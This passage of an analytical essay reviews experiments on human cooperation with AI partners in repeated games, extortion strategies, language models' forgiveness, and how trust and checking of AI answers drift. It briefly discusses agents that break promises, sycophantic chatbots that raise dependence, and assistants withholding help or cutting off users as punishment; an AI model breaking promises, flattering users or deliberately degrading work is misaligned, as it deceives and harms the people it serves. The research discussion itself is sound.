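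In the October version, human pairs reached 80% cooperation in the last three games, slightly below the AI's partners. Human pairs from a similar population playing the same game therefore reached roughly the level that had looked like a ceiling on cooperation with machines.

The noise makes the borrowed comparison look even worse. It lowers the average payoff from cooperating and raises the confidence a player needs in her partner from 27% to 40%, which ought to make cooperation rarer. Yet Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated 90% of the time with chat every round, against 76% for the new pairs. The rules of the game can't explain a gap in that direction. Something about the participants or the procedure must, and in March that unknown difference passed for an effect of the AI. (The March version also gave 40% as the necessary confidence in its own game, because it overstated the loss from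 cooperating with a defector.)

### Why high cooperation hides people's strategies

The October version reports that people cooperated at similar rates with humans and the AI but used different strategies. Among those who chatted every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against humans, at 40%, but did not appear against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, compared with 15% against humans. Taken at face value, these results suggest that people were less wary of the AI than of each other.

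These percentages are estimates. Researchers list candidate strategies, calculate how probable each person's moves would be under each one, allowing for occasional slips, and find the mixture of strategies that best fits everyone's moves. The method can't distinguish these strategies when both players always cooperate, because all three then prescribe the same moves. One defection by the partner is enough to distinguish unconditional cooperation from the other two, but to distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, the partner must defect and then cooperate again.

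Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that high cooperation makes their estimates less precise. The problem is probably worse for people who played GPT-5.2 than for those who played other humans. Human partners sometimes defected first, which showed how the other player responded to defection. GPT-5.2 almost never did, so people paired with it seldom faced a defection unless they had already defected themselves. Some of the "unconditional cooperators" may be people whose partner never gave them cause to retaliate.

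Two further results suggest that these estimates are weak evidence. People who chatted with the AI only once, before play, cooperated as often as those who chatted every round, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first against either group. Yet the method classified 56% of the people who chatted once as grim trigger players, the least forgiving of the three strategies. When the March version estimated the strategies of people who chatted every round from only their last three games, the share of unconditional cooperators fell from 40% to 12%, and the share of tit-for-tat players rose from zero to 21%. The players may have changed that much, but ten rounds per person is also very little data for choosing among six strategies.

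### Partners known only by their moves

In a much longer game without chat, knowing that the partner was a machine substantially reduced cooperation. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people recruited online each played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds. About half played another person, and half played S++, an algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Within each half, some people were told the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine and others were told the opposite, which separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people were told about it.

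People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a human, mostly because cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds while the bot kept it steady. But people who believed they were playing a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, whether or not they were right. A bot that passed as human elicited more cooperation than a real human did, while a bot that people knew was a bot started out with less and matched the human pairs only after many rounds, when their cooperation had fallen to the same level.

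The label made no significant difference in the first round, but in the second and third, people were significantly less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. People seem to have begun with similar intentions and then given the machine less credit for what it did. Fifty rounds of experience did not correct this, and neither did telling 190 further participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human.

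S++ also became less likely to attempt cooperation. It keeps a running estimate of its expected payoff, starting at the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the lower the estimate falls, the less likely it is to attempt cooperation. The estimate generally fell when S++ played with people, and it fell further when they knew they were playing with an algorithm. People's lower cooperation therefore reduced the algorithm's attempts to cooperate, the effect that Karpus and colleagues warned of two years later.

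Blonski and colleagues took more care to keep the partner's behavior the same. Besides the profit-maximizing algorithm, they built one that copied the recorded moves of people who had been in the same situation, and they told participants truthfully which partner they had. At all three values of δ, people cooperated most with humans, less with the imitator and least with the profit-maximizer. The drop between humans and the imitator comes from the label, since the imitator behaved as much like a human as the researchers could manage. The further drop with the profit-maximizer comes from its aim or the moves that followed from it. But nobody received the algorithms' earnings, and the instructions did not mention them. If participants assumed that nobody received them, part of the first drop may have occurred because people care less about a machine's share when no person benefits, as von Schenk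 and colleagues found.

Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues avoided this problem because their artificial agent earned money for a person, but they still found less cooperation with it over repeated rounds. An earlier version of the study, *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2021), describes the agent as an AI trained on the moves of people in the all-human sessions, so it was also a kind of imitator.

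Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues used games with a known last round, in which each player does best to defect. Because both players can foresee this, cooperating in the second-to-last round can't lead to cooperation in the last, so they should defect in both. The same reasoning carries back to the first round. People rarely follow it all the way, and cooperation in such games depends largely on each player's hope that the other won't either. A player who expects their partner to keep cooperating for a while can gain by defecting first. The researchers found that more people did this to the artificial agent than to humans.

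### Groups and investments

Office software and shared assistants often deal with several people at once. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three, each with a programmed fourth player that the instructions described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the giver and 1.5 to the group as a whole, so each member earned the most by giving nothing, while the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

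Mutzner and colleagues found almost no difference in contributions between groups with and without an AI, although they had predicted lower contributions in groups with one. Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 whether or not the group was described as including an AI. The estimated effect of the AI label was about half a token, with a 90% confidence interval from roughly four tokens lower to three higher. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and this response was about as strong in both kinds of group. Participants from both also cooperated at similar rates in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards. The researchers call this "normative equivalence", meaning that the same habits of matching what others do sustain cooperation with or without an AI in the group.

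The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the name implies. The programmed player followed one of three rules: it always gave 100 tokens, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The choice of rule made no significant difference to what people contributed either. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth player had done. If they hardly reacted to whether it gave everything or nothing, their lack of reaction to its label is weak evidence that labels don't matter. The statistical model also accounts for repeated decisions by the same person but not for group members' influence on one another, so the true margin of error is probably wider than four tokens. The experiment does show that a single AI among a majority of humans need not spoil cooperation. But in research that Mutzner and colleagues cite, people who believed that all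 their partners were machines cooperated less.

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found that people playing a repeated trust game came to invest more often in partners described as AI than in partners described as human. Each of the 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, deciding in each round whether to invest. The partners had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of returning the investment. Participants invested equally often in both kinds of partner at first. The difference emerged mainly because they were less likely to stop investing in the AI after a loss. After a gain, they treated both kinds of partner alike.

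Tan and colleagues described this with a reinforcement-learning model, in which a person keeps an estimate of what investing is worth and corrects it after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate).

The model has one learning rate for good results and another for bad ones. The rate for bad results was lower with AI partners, so people lowered their estimates less after a loss. In an invented example, a person whose estimate is 0.6 loses her stake, a result of 0. Her estimate falls to 0.36 with a learning rate of 0.4, but only to 0.48 with a rate of 0.2. People's choices also followed their estimates less closely with AI partners, which the researchers describe as more exploration.

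The paper concludes that trust in AI is more resilient, but the data fit poor trust calibration equally well. Investment in human partners fell faster the less often they returned it, as it should, whereas investment in AI partners followed much the same course whether they paid back 25% or 75% of the time. The partners' returns were also random and did not depend on what the participant had done, so continuing to invest could not make a partner more cooperative. Perhaps participants responded differently because they saw losses to AI as bad luck and losses to people as betrayal.

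This looks like the reverse of what Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found, where people cooperated less in response to the same moves when they thought a bot had made them. But the first player in a trust game decides only whether to take a risk, and has no chance to exploit a cooperative partner. Players in a prisoner's dilemma do have that chance, so a low rate of cooperation there can come from fear of the partner or from willingness to take advantage of it. The results are consistent if people are at least as willing to rely on a machine as on a person but care less about treating it fairly, which is also how first and second players behaved in Karpus and colleagues' one-off trust game.

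### What could explain the differences

| Study | Machine partner | Length of game | Cooperation compared with a human partner or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2, with chat | δ = 0.8 | 8 points higher, then 3 |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | S++ | 50 rounds or more | about 10 points lower |
| Blonski and colleagues | imitator or profit-maximizer | δ = 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85 | lower |
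| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | AI trained on human play | fixed number of rounds | lower |
| Mutzner and colleagues | scripted member of a group | 10 rounds | no clear difference |
| Tan and colleagues | random returns | 20 rounds per partner | more investment |

The length of the game is the least promising explanation for lower cooperation with machines. Blonski and colleagues found this difference in games that had no known end, even at δ = 0.85, where cooperating was the safer choice. A known last round may still have encouraged people to exploit the agent in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment.

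The machine itself matters more, since "AI partner" covers very different programs. In *Algorithmic cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that algorithms using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, tend to cooperate less than humans do, particularly when cooperation is risky. GPT-5.2 began nearly every game by cooperating, before it had learned anything about its partner. People would have good reason to be cautious with the Q-learning algorithms but not with GPT-5.2. Still, the machine's conduct can't be the whole explanation, because the label alone lowered cooperation in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, where the bot ran the same program under either description.

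The studies also differ in their participants. Blonski and colleagues saw more cooperation at low values of δ than earlier studies had, and suggest this is because they recruited online while most earlier studies used students in laboratories. The people who played S++ in 2019 had probably never talked with a capable chatbot, which is almost certainly not true of students in 2026. Familiarity with chatbots may have weakened the bias against machines, but no experiment in the table compares familiar and unfamiliar participants.

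The remaining factor, chat, has the strongest evidence behind it. It raised cooperation with the same model in the same game by about 35 percentage points, and a 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues had already found that even pre-written messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the machine penalty disappears once people can communicate, but they had no human pairs who played without chat, so they can't show that there was a penalty to remove. If such pairs would have cooperated about 49% of the time, as people did with the model, there was no gap for chat to close. A rate of 65% would mean that chat closed a gap of 16 points. Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated only 26% of the time without chat, which would make the penalty negative, but they played the noisy game, so the rates may not be comparable.

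## Which AI conduct draws cooperation and which loses it

GPT-5.2 often told its partners that it would cooperate as long as they did. An unconditional promise would have sounded kinder, but it would have given them a reason to exploit the model.

### The cost of unconditional help

In the game with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8, a person's average total depends on her own plan and on the AI's:

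| Her plan | AI always cooperates | AI plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 150 | 150 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | 157 | 133 |
| Defect throughout | 185 | 105 |

If she defects only in the first round against tit-for-tat, she earns 37 points in that round. In the second round she cooperates again while the AI copies her defection, so she gets 0. The game has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of reaching a third round, and if it does, she gets 30 points a round from then on, for an average of 150. Her average total is therefore 37 + 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133.

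A person who always defects against an AI that always cooperates earns 35 points more than she would by cooperating, and the AI earns nothing. Only her goodwill can prevent this, and many people feel little guilt about exploiting a machine.

Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection can set off a long exchange of retaliation. A generous version overlooks some defections, retaliating against each one only with probability q. Someone who always defects then gets 37 points in the first round and an average of 37 − 20q in each later round, for a total of 185 − 80q. That is no better than the 150 points from steady cooperation once q reaches 7/16, or about 44%. Deterring a single defection requires a q of only about 29%. The AI could therefore forgive more than half of all defections and still leave a self-interested person with no reason to defect.

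### Extortion and fairness

By this reasoning, any rule that makes cooperation profitable should lead people to cooperate, even one that gives the AI most of the gains. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such rules on 60 students. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs without learning whether the partner was a person or a computer. All four programs made full cooperation the most profitable reply.

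Two of the programs were extortionate. They opened with a defection, never cooperated after the student had defected, and sometimes defected after the student had cooperated. The harsher one cooperated only 69% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. Its probabilities ensured that, over a long game, its gain above the mutual-defection payoff would be about three times the student's. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after the student had cooperated, and sometimes after the student had defected. But even the more generous one cooperated only 18% of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and the student had defected.

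Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Some students may not have worked out that cooperation paid, but the generous programs were just as complicated and students learned to cooperate with them.

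People who knew they were playing a machine eventually tolerated extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play either the harsher extortionate program or the more generous one for 60 or 500 rounds, and told only half of them that their partner was a computer. Among students who weren't told, the generous program earned more at both lengths, as Hilbe and colleagues had found. Among those who were, the two programs earned about the same over 60 rounds, but the extortionate program earned 30% more over 500.

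In those long games, where students knew they were playing a computer, they cooperated 68% of the time with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one, but the difference was not significant. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points a round, and mutual defection earned each 1. The extortionate program averaged 2.94 points, so under its three-to-one rule students got about 1.65, compared with about 2.75 against the generous program.

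People can therefore cooperate with a machine at a high rate and still get a bad deal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, which would let them concentrate on their own earnings. If so, the attitude that lets people exploit a cooperative machine without guilt may also make them vulnerable to a selfish one.

### Messages and facial expressions

In both extortion experiments, people had to infer the program's rule from its moves, and because the program chose partly at random, this took many rounds. An AI that can state its intentions saves its partner much of this work. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") that does so. It is the S++ algorithm from Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment with the addition of messages, and it works as follows:

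1. Before the game, S# calculates 13 candidate strategies from the payoffs. Five offer the partner some division of the gains and punish any departure from it. Five more pursue the same divisions without punishing. The remaining three include one that secures the best guaranteed payoff and one that learns how to respond to the partner's habits.
2. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration level, a running estimate of the payoff it can achieve.
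3. If the partner has proposed an acceptable plan, it considers only strategies that fit the plan, unless none of them could meet the aspiration level.
4. It chooses one of the remaining strategies, follows it for several rounds and then updates the aspiration level from the results.

The update is a weighted average:

new level = w × old level + (1 − w) × average payoff in the latest rounds.

In an invented example, w is 0.8, the aspiration level is 30 and recent earnings are 17 a round, so the aspiration level falls to 27.4. A strategy that can earn at most 28 a round can now meet the aspiration level, which it could not do before. A strategy that keeps meeting the aspiration level tends to stay in use.

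The punishing strategies stop punishing as soon as the partner is no better off than if she had cooperated. At the payoffs in the table above, one round would be enough. The partner gets 37 points for defecting and at most 17 in the round of punishment, a total of 54, whereas two rounds of cooperation would have earned her 60.

S# chooses its messages from a fixed list, based on what has happened in the game. It proposes a plan and threatens to punish a partner who departs from it. It praises a partner who complies and complains to one who does not. If it punishes a partner, it announces the punishment and later its forgiveness. It stops sending messages when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, and it gives less weight to proposals from a partner who does not keep to them herself.

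In the final experiment, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. Without messages, pairs seldom settled into cooperation. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Since S# without messages is identical to S++, the improvement must come from communication, though the experiment can't separate the effect of S#'s messages from that of its responses to people's proposals. The interface also hid who the partner was, so the result shows how people respond to S#'s conduct when it might come from another person.

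Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than two people did. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two behaviors. S# usually did what it had proposed, and it seldom stopped cooperating once both sides had started. People often broke their proposals and often stopped cooperating, and they nearly always earned less after stopping. The researchers estimate that people who had matched S# in both behaviors would have cooperated almost as well as two copies of it.

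Signals can also affect how much people cooperate when they have no connection to what the AI will do next. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2019), 945 people in Japan and the United States played 20 rounds with a partner represented by a virtual face. Some were told that the partner was human and others that it was a machine, but it always followed the same script, which defected first and then played tit-for-tat. In one version, the face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the person. In another, the two expressions were swapped. People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the first face and 29% with the second.

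Cooperation with a neutral face was in between, at 37% to 39%, and did not differ significantly from cooperation with either of the other faces, so the experiment can't show whether the friendly face raised cooperation, the unfriendly one lowered it, or both. When the face appeared to come from the other country, people cooperated less with a supposed machine than with a supposed human, but this gap was not significant if the face was friendly. A designer could give the friendly face to an extortionate program. S#'s messages are a better basis for cooperation because they describe its planned moves, which its partner can check against what it does next.

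### Why a "fair" agent did better than a kind one

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent in a prisoner's dilemma. (A 2024 version was titled *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, so the two are not independent evidence.) All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differed only in the role their instructions described. The cooperative agent aimed to assist the person, the selfish agent aimed to maximize its own payoff, and the fair agent balanced its own interest with the common interest while slightly favouring its own. The instructions did not specify when to cooperate or whether to keep promises.

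The 1,152 participants, all students in China, each played ten rounds with either humans or one kind of agent. Before every round, each side sent two messages to the other. Half of the participants knew which kind of partner they had, and the rest knew only that it might be a human or a machine.

Among participants who knew what their partner was, cooperation with the fair agent was about as high as between humans. It was significantly lower with the cooperative agent, and lower still with the selfish one. All three agents often reached agreements to cooperate, so the difference lay in whether people kept them. People broke agreements with the fair agent less often than with the other two, but more often than with other humans. The main results were the same among participants who did not know.

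Direct reciprocity can't explain why people treated the fair agent better, although the result looks like the payoff comparison, with people exploiting the agent that never retaliates. Participants knew they met a new partner in every round, so no agent could later reward or punish them for how they had treated it. Within a single round, defecting gave a higher payoff than cooperating, whichever agent they faced.

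Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that the fair agent established a norm, meaning a belief about what most people do. After the game, participants guessed how often others in their group had cooperated, with a bonus for a correct answer. Those who had played the fair agent guessed highest, above even those who had played humans. Guesses among those who had played the cooperative agent split into two clusters, perhaps because some people thought it normal to return its cooperation and others thought it normal to exploit it. Participants' guesses predicted their own cooperation better than any of their other answers did. But people may assume that others behave as they do, so those who had cooperated for some other reason might also have guessed high.

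The researchers found that human cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agent did. By their published coefficients, the fitted curve rises from zero broken promises to a peak at about 18% and then falls. This correlation may simply reflect other differences between the three types of agent, which also negotiated and reasoned differently. Agents that never broke a promise were mostly the cooperative ones, agents that often did were mostly the selfish ones, and the fair agents lay in between. The result therefore gives designers no reason to build an AI that breaks promises. An experiment could test whether broken promises help by varying how often the same agent breaks them.

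### Helping everyone or only the deserving

An AI that helps everyone could still do good if people copy it. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, using a mathematical model of a population in which simulated people meet AI agents in single rounds. A "Samaritan" AI helps everyone, including defectors, while a "discriminatory" AI helps only those it considers cooperative.

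Which of them produces more cooperation depends on how strongly people respond to differences in success. In a rule common in such models, a person compares herself with someone who earns d points more and copies him with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β is called the intensity of selection. If d is 10 and β is 0.01, she copies him with a probability of about 52%, so his success hardly matters. With β at 1 she is almost certain to copy him. Zimmaro and colleagues found that Samaritan AI leads to more cooperation at low intensities and discriminatory AI at high ones.

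At high intensities, the likely reason is that discriminatory AI gives cooperators an advantage over defectors, while a Samaritan AI helps both equally. People then adopt the strategy that does better. The model also produced more cooperation when the simulated people could recognize AI agents and ignored how well those agents were doing. This makes sense, because an agent that helps defectors earns little and so makes cooperation look like a losing strategy.

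We can't tell from the model which intensity describes real people, but an experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues gives a small reason to be wary of relying on Samaritans. The cooperative agent in that experiment, like a Samaritan, helped everyone in single encounters, and people cooperated with it less than with the fair agent.

### How language models respond to defection

The designers of S# chose how it would punish and forgive. A language model's response to defection comes from its training and instructions, and a small change in the instructions can alter it. In the 2023 version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 was unforgiving, but it did forgive a defection if the researchers first told it that the other player could make mistakes. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added human players and reported that language models do particularly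 well in games like the prisoner's dilemma. An unforgiving player can still do well in these games by protecting its own score.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a tournament in which language models played against 240 established strategies. It describes the models as "nice" (they cooperate first), ready to retaliate, and generous. Its comparison with humans is less useful because it involved only ten people and the paper contradicts itself on whether people or models adapted faster when the opponent changed strategy.

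How readily a model forgives may also depend on how many past rounds it can see. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four games, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. The number of past rounds shown to the models ranged from none to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when shown two past rounds and 10% when shown 80. The prisoner's dilemma was a partial exception, with five of the seven models cooperating almost all the time whenever they could see at least one past round. But cooperation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, fell from 92% with two rounds to 21% with 80.

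The content of the history mattered more than its length. When the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. This may be because an old defection stays in the text and keeps giving the model a reason to retaliate, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 7% of rounds when it first had to write out its reasons.

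These were open models, several small and none among the most capable of 2026, and they played only against copies of themselves. A person can apologize, explain a mistake or start a new conversation, so the same decline may not occur with human partners. The experiment is still relevant to assistants with stored memory. If an assistant's notes about the tenant mention one bad-tempered week but omit the months of patience around it, they could have the opposite effect from the invented records.

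### Whether an assistant can withhold cooperation

In these games, defection is one of two permitted moves. An assistant that played tit-for-tat with the tenant would have to respond to bad treatment with deliberately poor work. She might not be able to tell this from incompetence, and she could lose the dispute because of it. It is also unclear what would count as a defection on her side. She might be rude, lie about the lease or send a letter without checking it, but only the lie clearly resembles breaking an agreement.

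An assistant can instead withhold help openly, by declining a request or by refusing to continue until she supplies the lease. But most refusals are not reciprocity. An assistant should refuse to help forge a signature whether the user is polite or rude, so the refusal gives users no reason to treat it better. Withholding can also develop unintentionally, as when Composer's training began to favour asking questions over making risky edits.

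Ending the conversation with an abusive user would come closest to the punishments in the games. It works like grim trigger, but only within that conversation. If the user can immediately open a new one with an equally helpful assistant, she still earns 37 points a round by always defecting, for an average total of 185, the same as against an AI that always cooperates.

The threat has force only if starting again costs her something. Suppose she loses c points each time, perhaps because she has to explain her case again. On average there are four rounds after the first, so constant defection now earns

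37 + 4 × (37 − c) = 185 − 4c.

This falls to 150 points, the same as steady cooperation, when c reaches 8.75, which is more than the 7 points she gains from each defection. A tenant who has spent weeks building up the history of her dispute in one conversation might lose that much by starting a new one, but someone who asks unrelated questions would lose almost nothing. Memory that carries her case over would reduce her loss. If the memory also recorded her behavior, the assistant could keep withholding help in the new conversation, but it would then need some way to forgive her.

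## How trust, checking and overreliance change with use

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players learn each other's move at the end of every round. A tenant who asks an assistant how much notice her lease requires doesn't find out whether the answer is right unless she looks up the rule herself. That takes time, so she checks less as good results raise her trust. She then misses more errors, which makes the results look even better and raises her trust further.

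Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a user checks one answer in five, chosen at random, and counts the rest as correct. Of 100 answers, 10 are wrong, and her 20 checks find 2 of them on average. She sees an error rate of 2% and infers that the assistant is 98% accurate. If this good opinion leads her to check only one answer in ten, she will see an error rate of 1% and infer 99% accuracy, although the assistant's accuracy has not changed. If the true error rate is e and she checks a share c of the answers, she sees an error rate of c × e.

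She found 2 errors in the 20 answers she checked, which is a rate of 10%, but she mistakenly divided by all 100 answers and got 2%. Other people may find some of the 8 errors she missed, for instance when the landlord's lawyer points one out. If they find a quarter of them, her estimate rises to 4%, which is still far too low.

The mistake could lead her to stop checking answers when she should check them all. Suppose a check takes one minute and an unnoticed error loses her 20 minutes later. At the true error rate, she loses an average of two minutes per unchecked answer, so every answer is worth checking. Her estimate of the error rate implies an average loss of only 0.4 minutes, which makes checking seem a waste of time. If she stops checking, she saves 100 minutes over 100 answers but loses 200 to errors.

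### Trust as a decision to check less

Checking less can still be sensible. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat trust as exactly this decision and ask when it pays. They use a mathematical model of a population that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma and copies whichever strategies do well. Finding out what the partner did costs ε points each time. Their trusting strategy works as follows:

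1. It starts as tit-for-tat and checks the partner's move in every round.
2. Once it has seen θ more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates without checking, except for a random check with probability p in each round.
3. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.

In the standard version of the model, each player gets 1 point when both cooperate and nothing when both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. The game lasts 50 rounds, θ is 3, and p and ε are both 0.25. Against a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat loses 12.5 points to checking and ends with 37.5. The trusting strategy loses 0.75 points to checking in the first three rounds and about 2.9 in the other 47, and ends with about 46.3.

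A partner can exploit this by cooperating for three rounds and then defecting for good. The trusting player, checking at random, catches it after four rounds of defection on average. By then the partner has gained about 8 points and the trusting player has lost 4. But a partner that kept cooperating would have earned 47 points over the remaining 47 rounds, so betrayal is a poor plan against someone who checks a quarter of the time. With these payoffs, betrayal earns more than cooperation only when the trusting player checks less than about once in 29 rounds.

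Han and colleagues found that the trusting strategy did best at an intermediate rate of checking, except when checking took no effort. Frequent checks waste effort, and rare ones let exploiters prosper. In shorter games with very high stakes, exploiters took over almost completely, because they gained more from a single betrayal than from the cooperation that honesty would have brought. When checking took little effort and trusting players rarely did it, the population cooperated less than it would have without trusting players.

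The paper's example is a shop's virtual sales agent, which might recommend suitable products and later start pushing expensive ones. The model fits that case better than it fits an assistant that makes honest mistakes at random, because such an assistant never starts exploiting the user. The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that the exploiter knows exactly when its partner has relaxed its checks. Han and colleagues call the second assumption the worst case, though a company that records how its customers behave could come close to having that knowledge.

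Checking less has a further advantage when players sometimes defect by accident. A trusting player who doesn't check after such a defection keeps cooperating, while a tit-for-tat player would retaliate. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) found that this helped cooperation in every type of game they studied when accidents were moderately common. The comparison with AI advice doesn't hold here, because an overlooked defection in the model does harm for only one round, while a wrong notice period that the user misses stays in the letter.

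### Whether yielding earns trust

If people trusted a machine more because it had deferred to them, reciprocity itself would produce reliance. Something similar happens between people. *Reciprocity of social influence* (2018) found that people listened more to partners who had listened to them. Participants estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, saw a partner's estimate and could then move their own towards it. A computer generated the partner's estimates in the same way whether the partner was yielding or stubborn, so yielding did not indicate accuracy.

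When Mahmoodi and colleagues told participants that their partner was a computer, they no longer reciprocated by giving more weight to a partner who had yielded to them, and most gave such a partner slightly less. Yet participants relied on the computer more overall, moving 42% of the distance towards its estimates on average, compared with 34% when they believed the partner was human.

Yielding may even make a machine seem less competent. Zonca and colleagues had people estimate lengths alongside either a humanoid robot or a computer. When the robot often yielded, people seemed to take this as a sign of incompetence, and their own first estimates became less accurate. But in their final decisions, which they knew the robot could see, they moved towards its estimates as much as before. The researchers suggest that people were reluctant to show the robot their loss of confidence, which would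 be a weak form of reciprocity.

Sycophantic chatbots seem to have the opposite effect. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 experiment found that they increase users' trust and dependence. The effects may differ because users saw the robot abandon its own estimate, whereas a chatbot that agrees from the start appears to have reached the user's conclusion independently.

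### When the user's judgement changes

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that an AI can change the judgement its users rely on to check it. They first showed 50 people brief displays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the displays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

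The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a classifier has little other information to predict from, favouring the more common answer improves its predictions. A version trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias kept the bias at 3 points, while a version trained on random labels with the same bias answered "more sad" every time.

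A new group of people then did the task with the biased classifier. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change their mind. Before working with the AI, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, the share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They took on the AI's bias even though they kept their own answer about two times in three when it disagreed with them.

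Bias grew when people worked with answers they knew came from an AI, but not when they worked with other humans' answers. It grew less when the AI's answers were labelled as human, so both the answers themselves and people's beliefs about the AI probably contributed. The experiment ran the sequence from people to AI to other people only once, and Glickman and Sharot infer that bias would keep growing if a new AI learned from the second group. They also report that an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

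Such drift is a serious problem for someone who checks an AI against her own impression. As she comes to share the AI's errors, she will catch fewer of them, and her growing agreement with it will look like evidence that it is reliable. This weakness affects judgments such as whether a letter sounds reasonable, but not checks against the text of a statute.

An AI's track record can also mislead because people may adapt to its predictions. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, let people take either two boxes or just one of them, Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% of people in the first study took only Box B, compared with 26%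 when a random wheel determined the contents.

In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. The "AI" was a fixed rule that always predicted Box B alone for half the participants and both boxes for the other half. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, mainly because participants who were always predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

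Ordinary learning could explain much of it. For those people Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had good reason to take the dollar next time. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% even as its record improved, so the record did not mislead them. It would be more likely to mislead an outsider, such as a manager who looks only at how often a system's predictions come true.

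### What users of coding agents still check

Laboratory tasks last about an hour, while programmers have used coding agents for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

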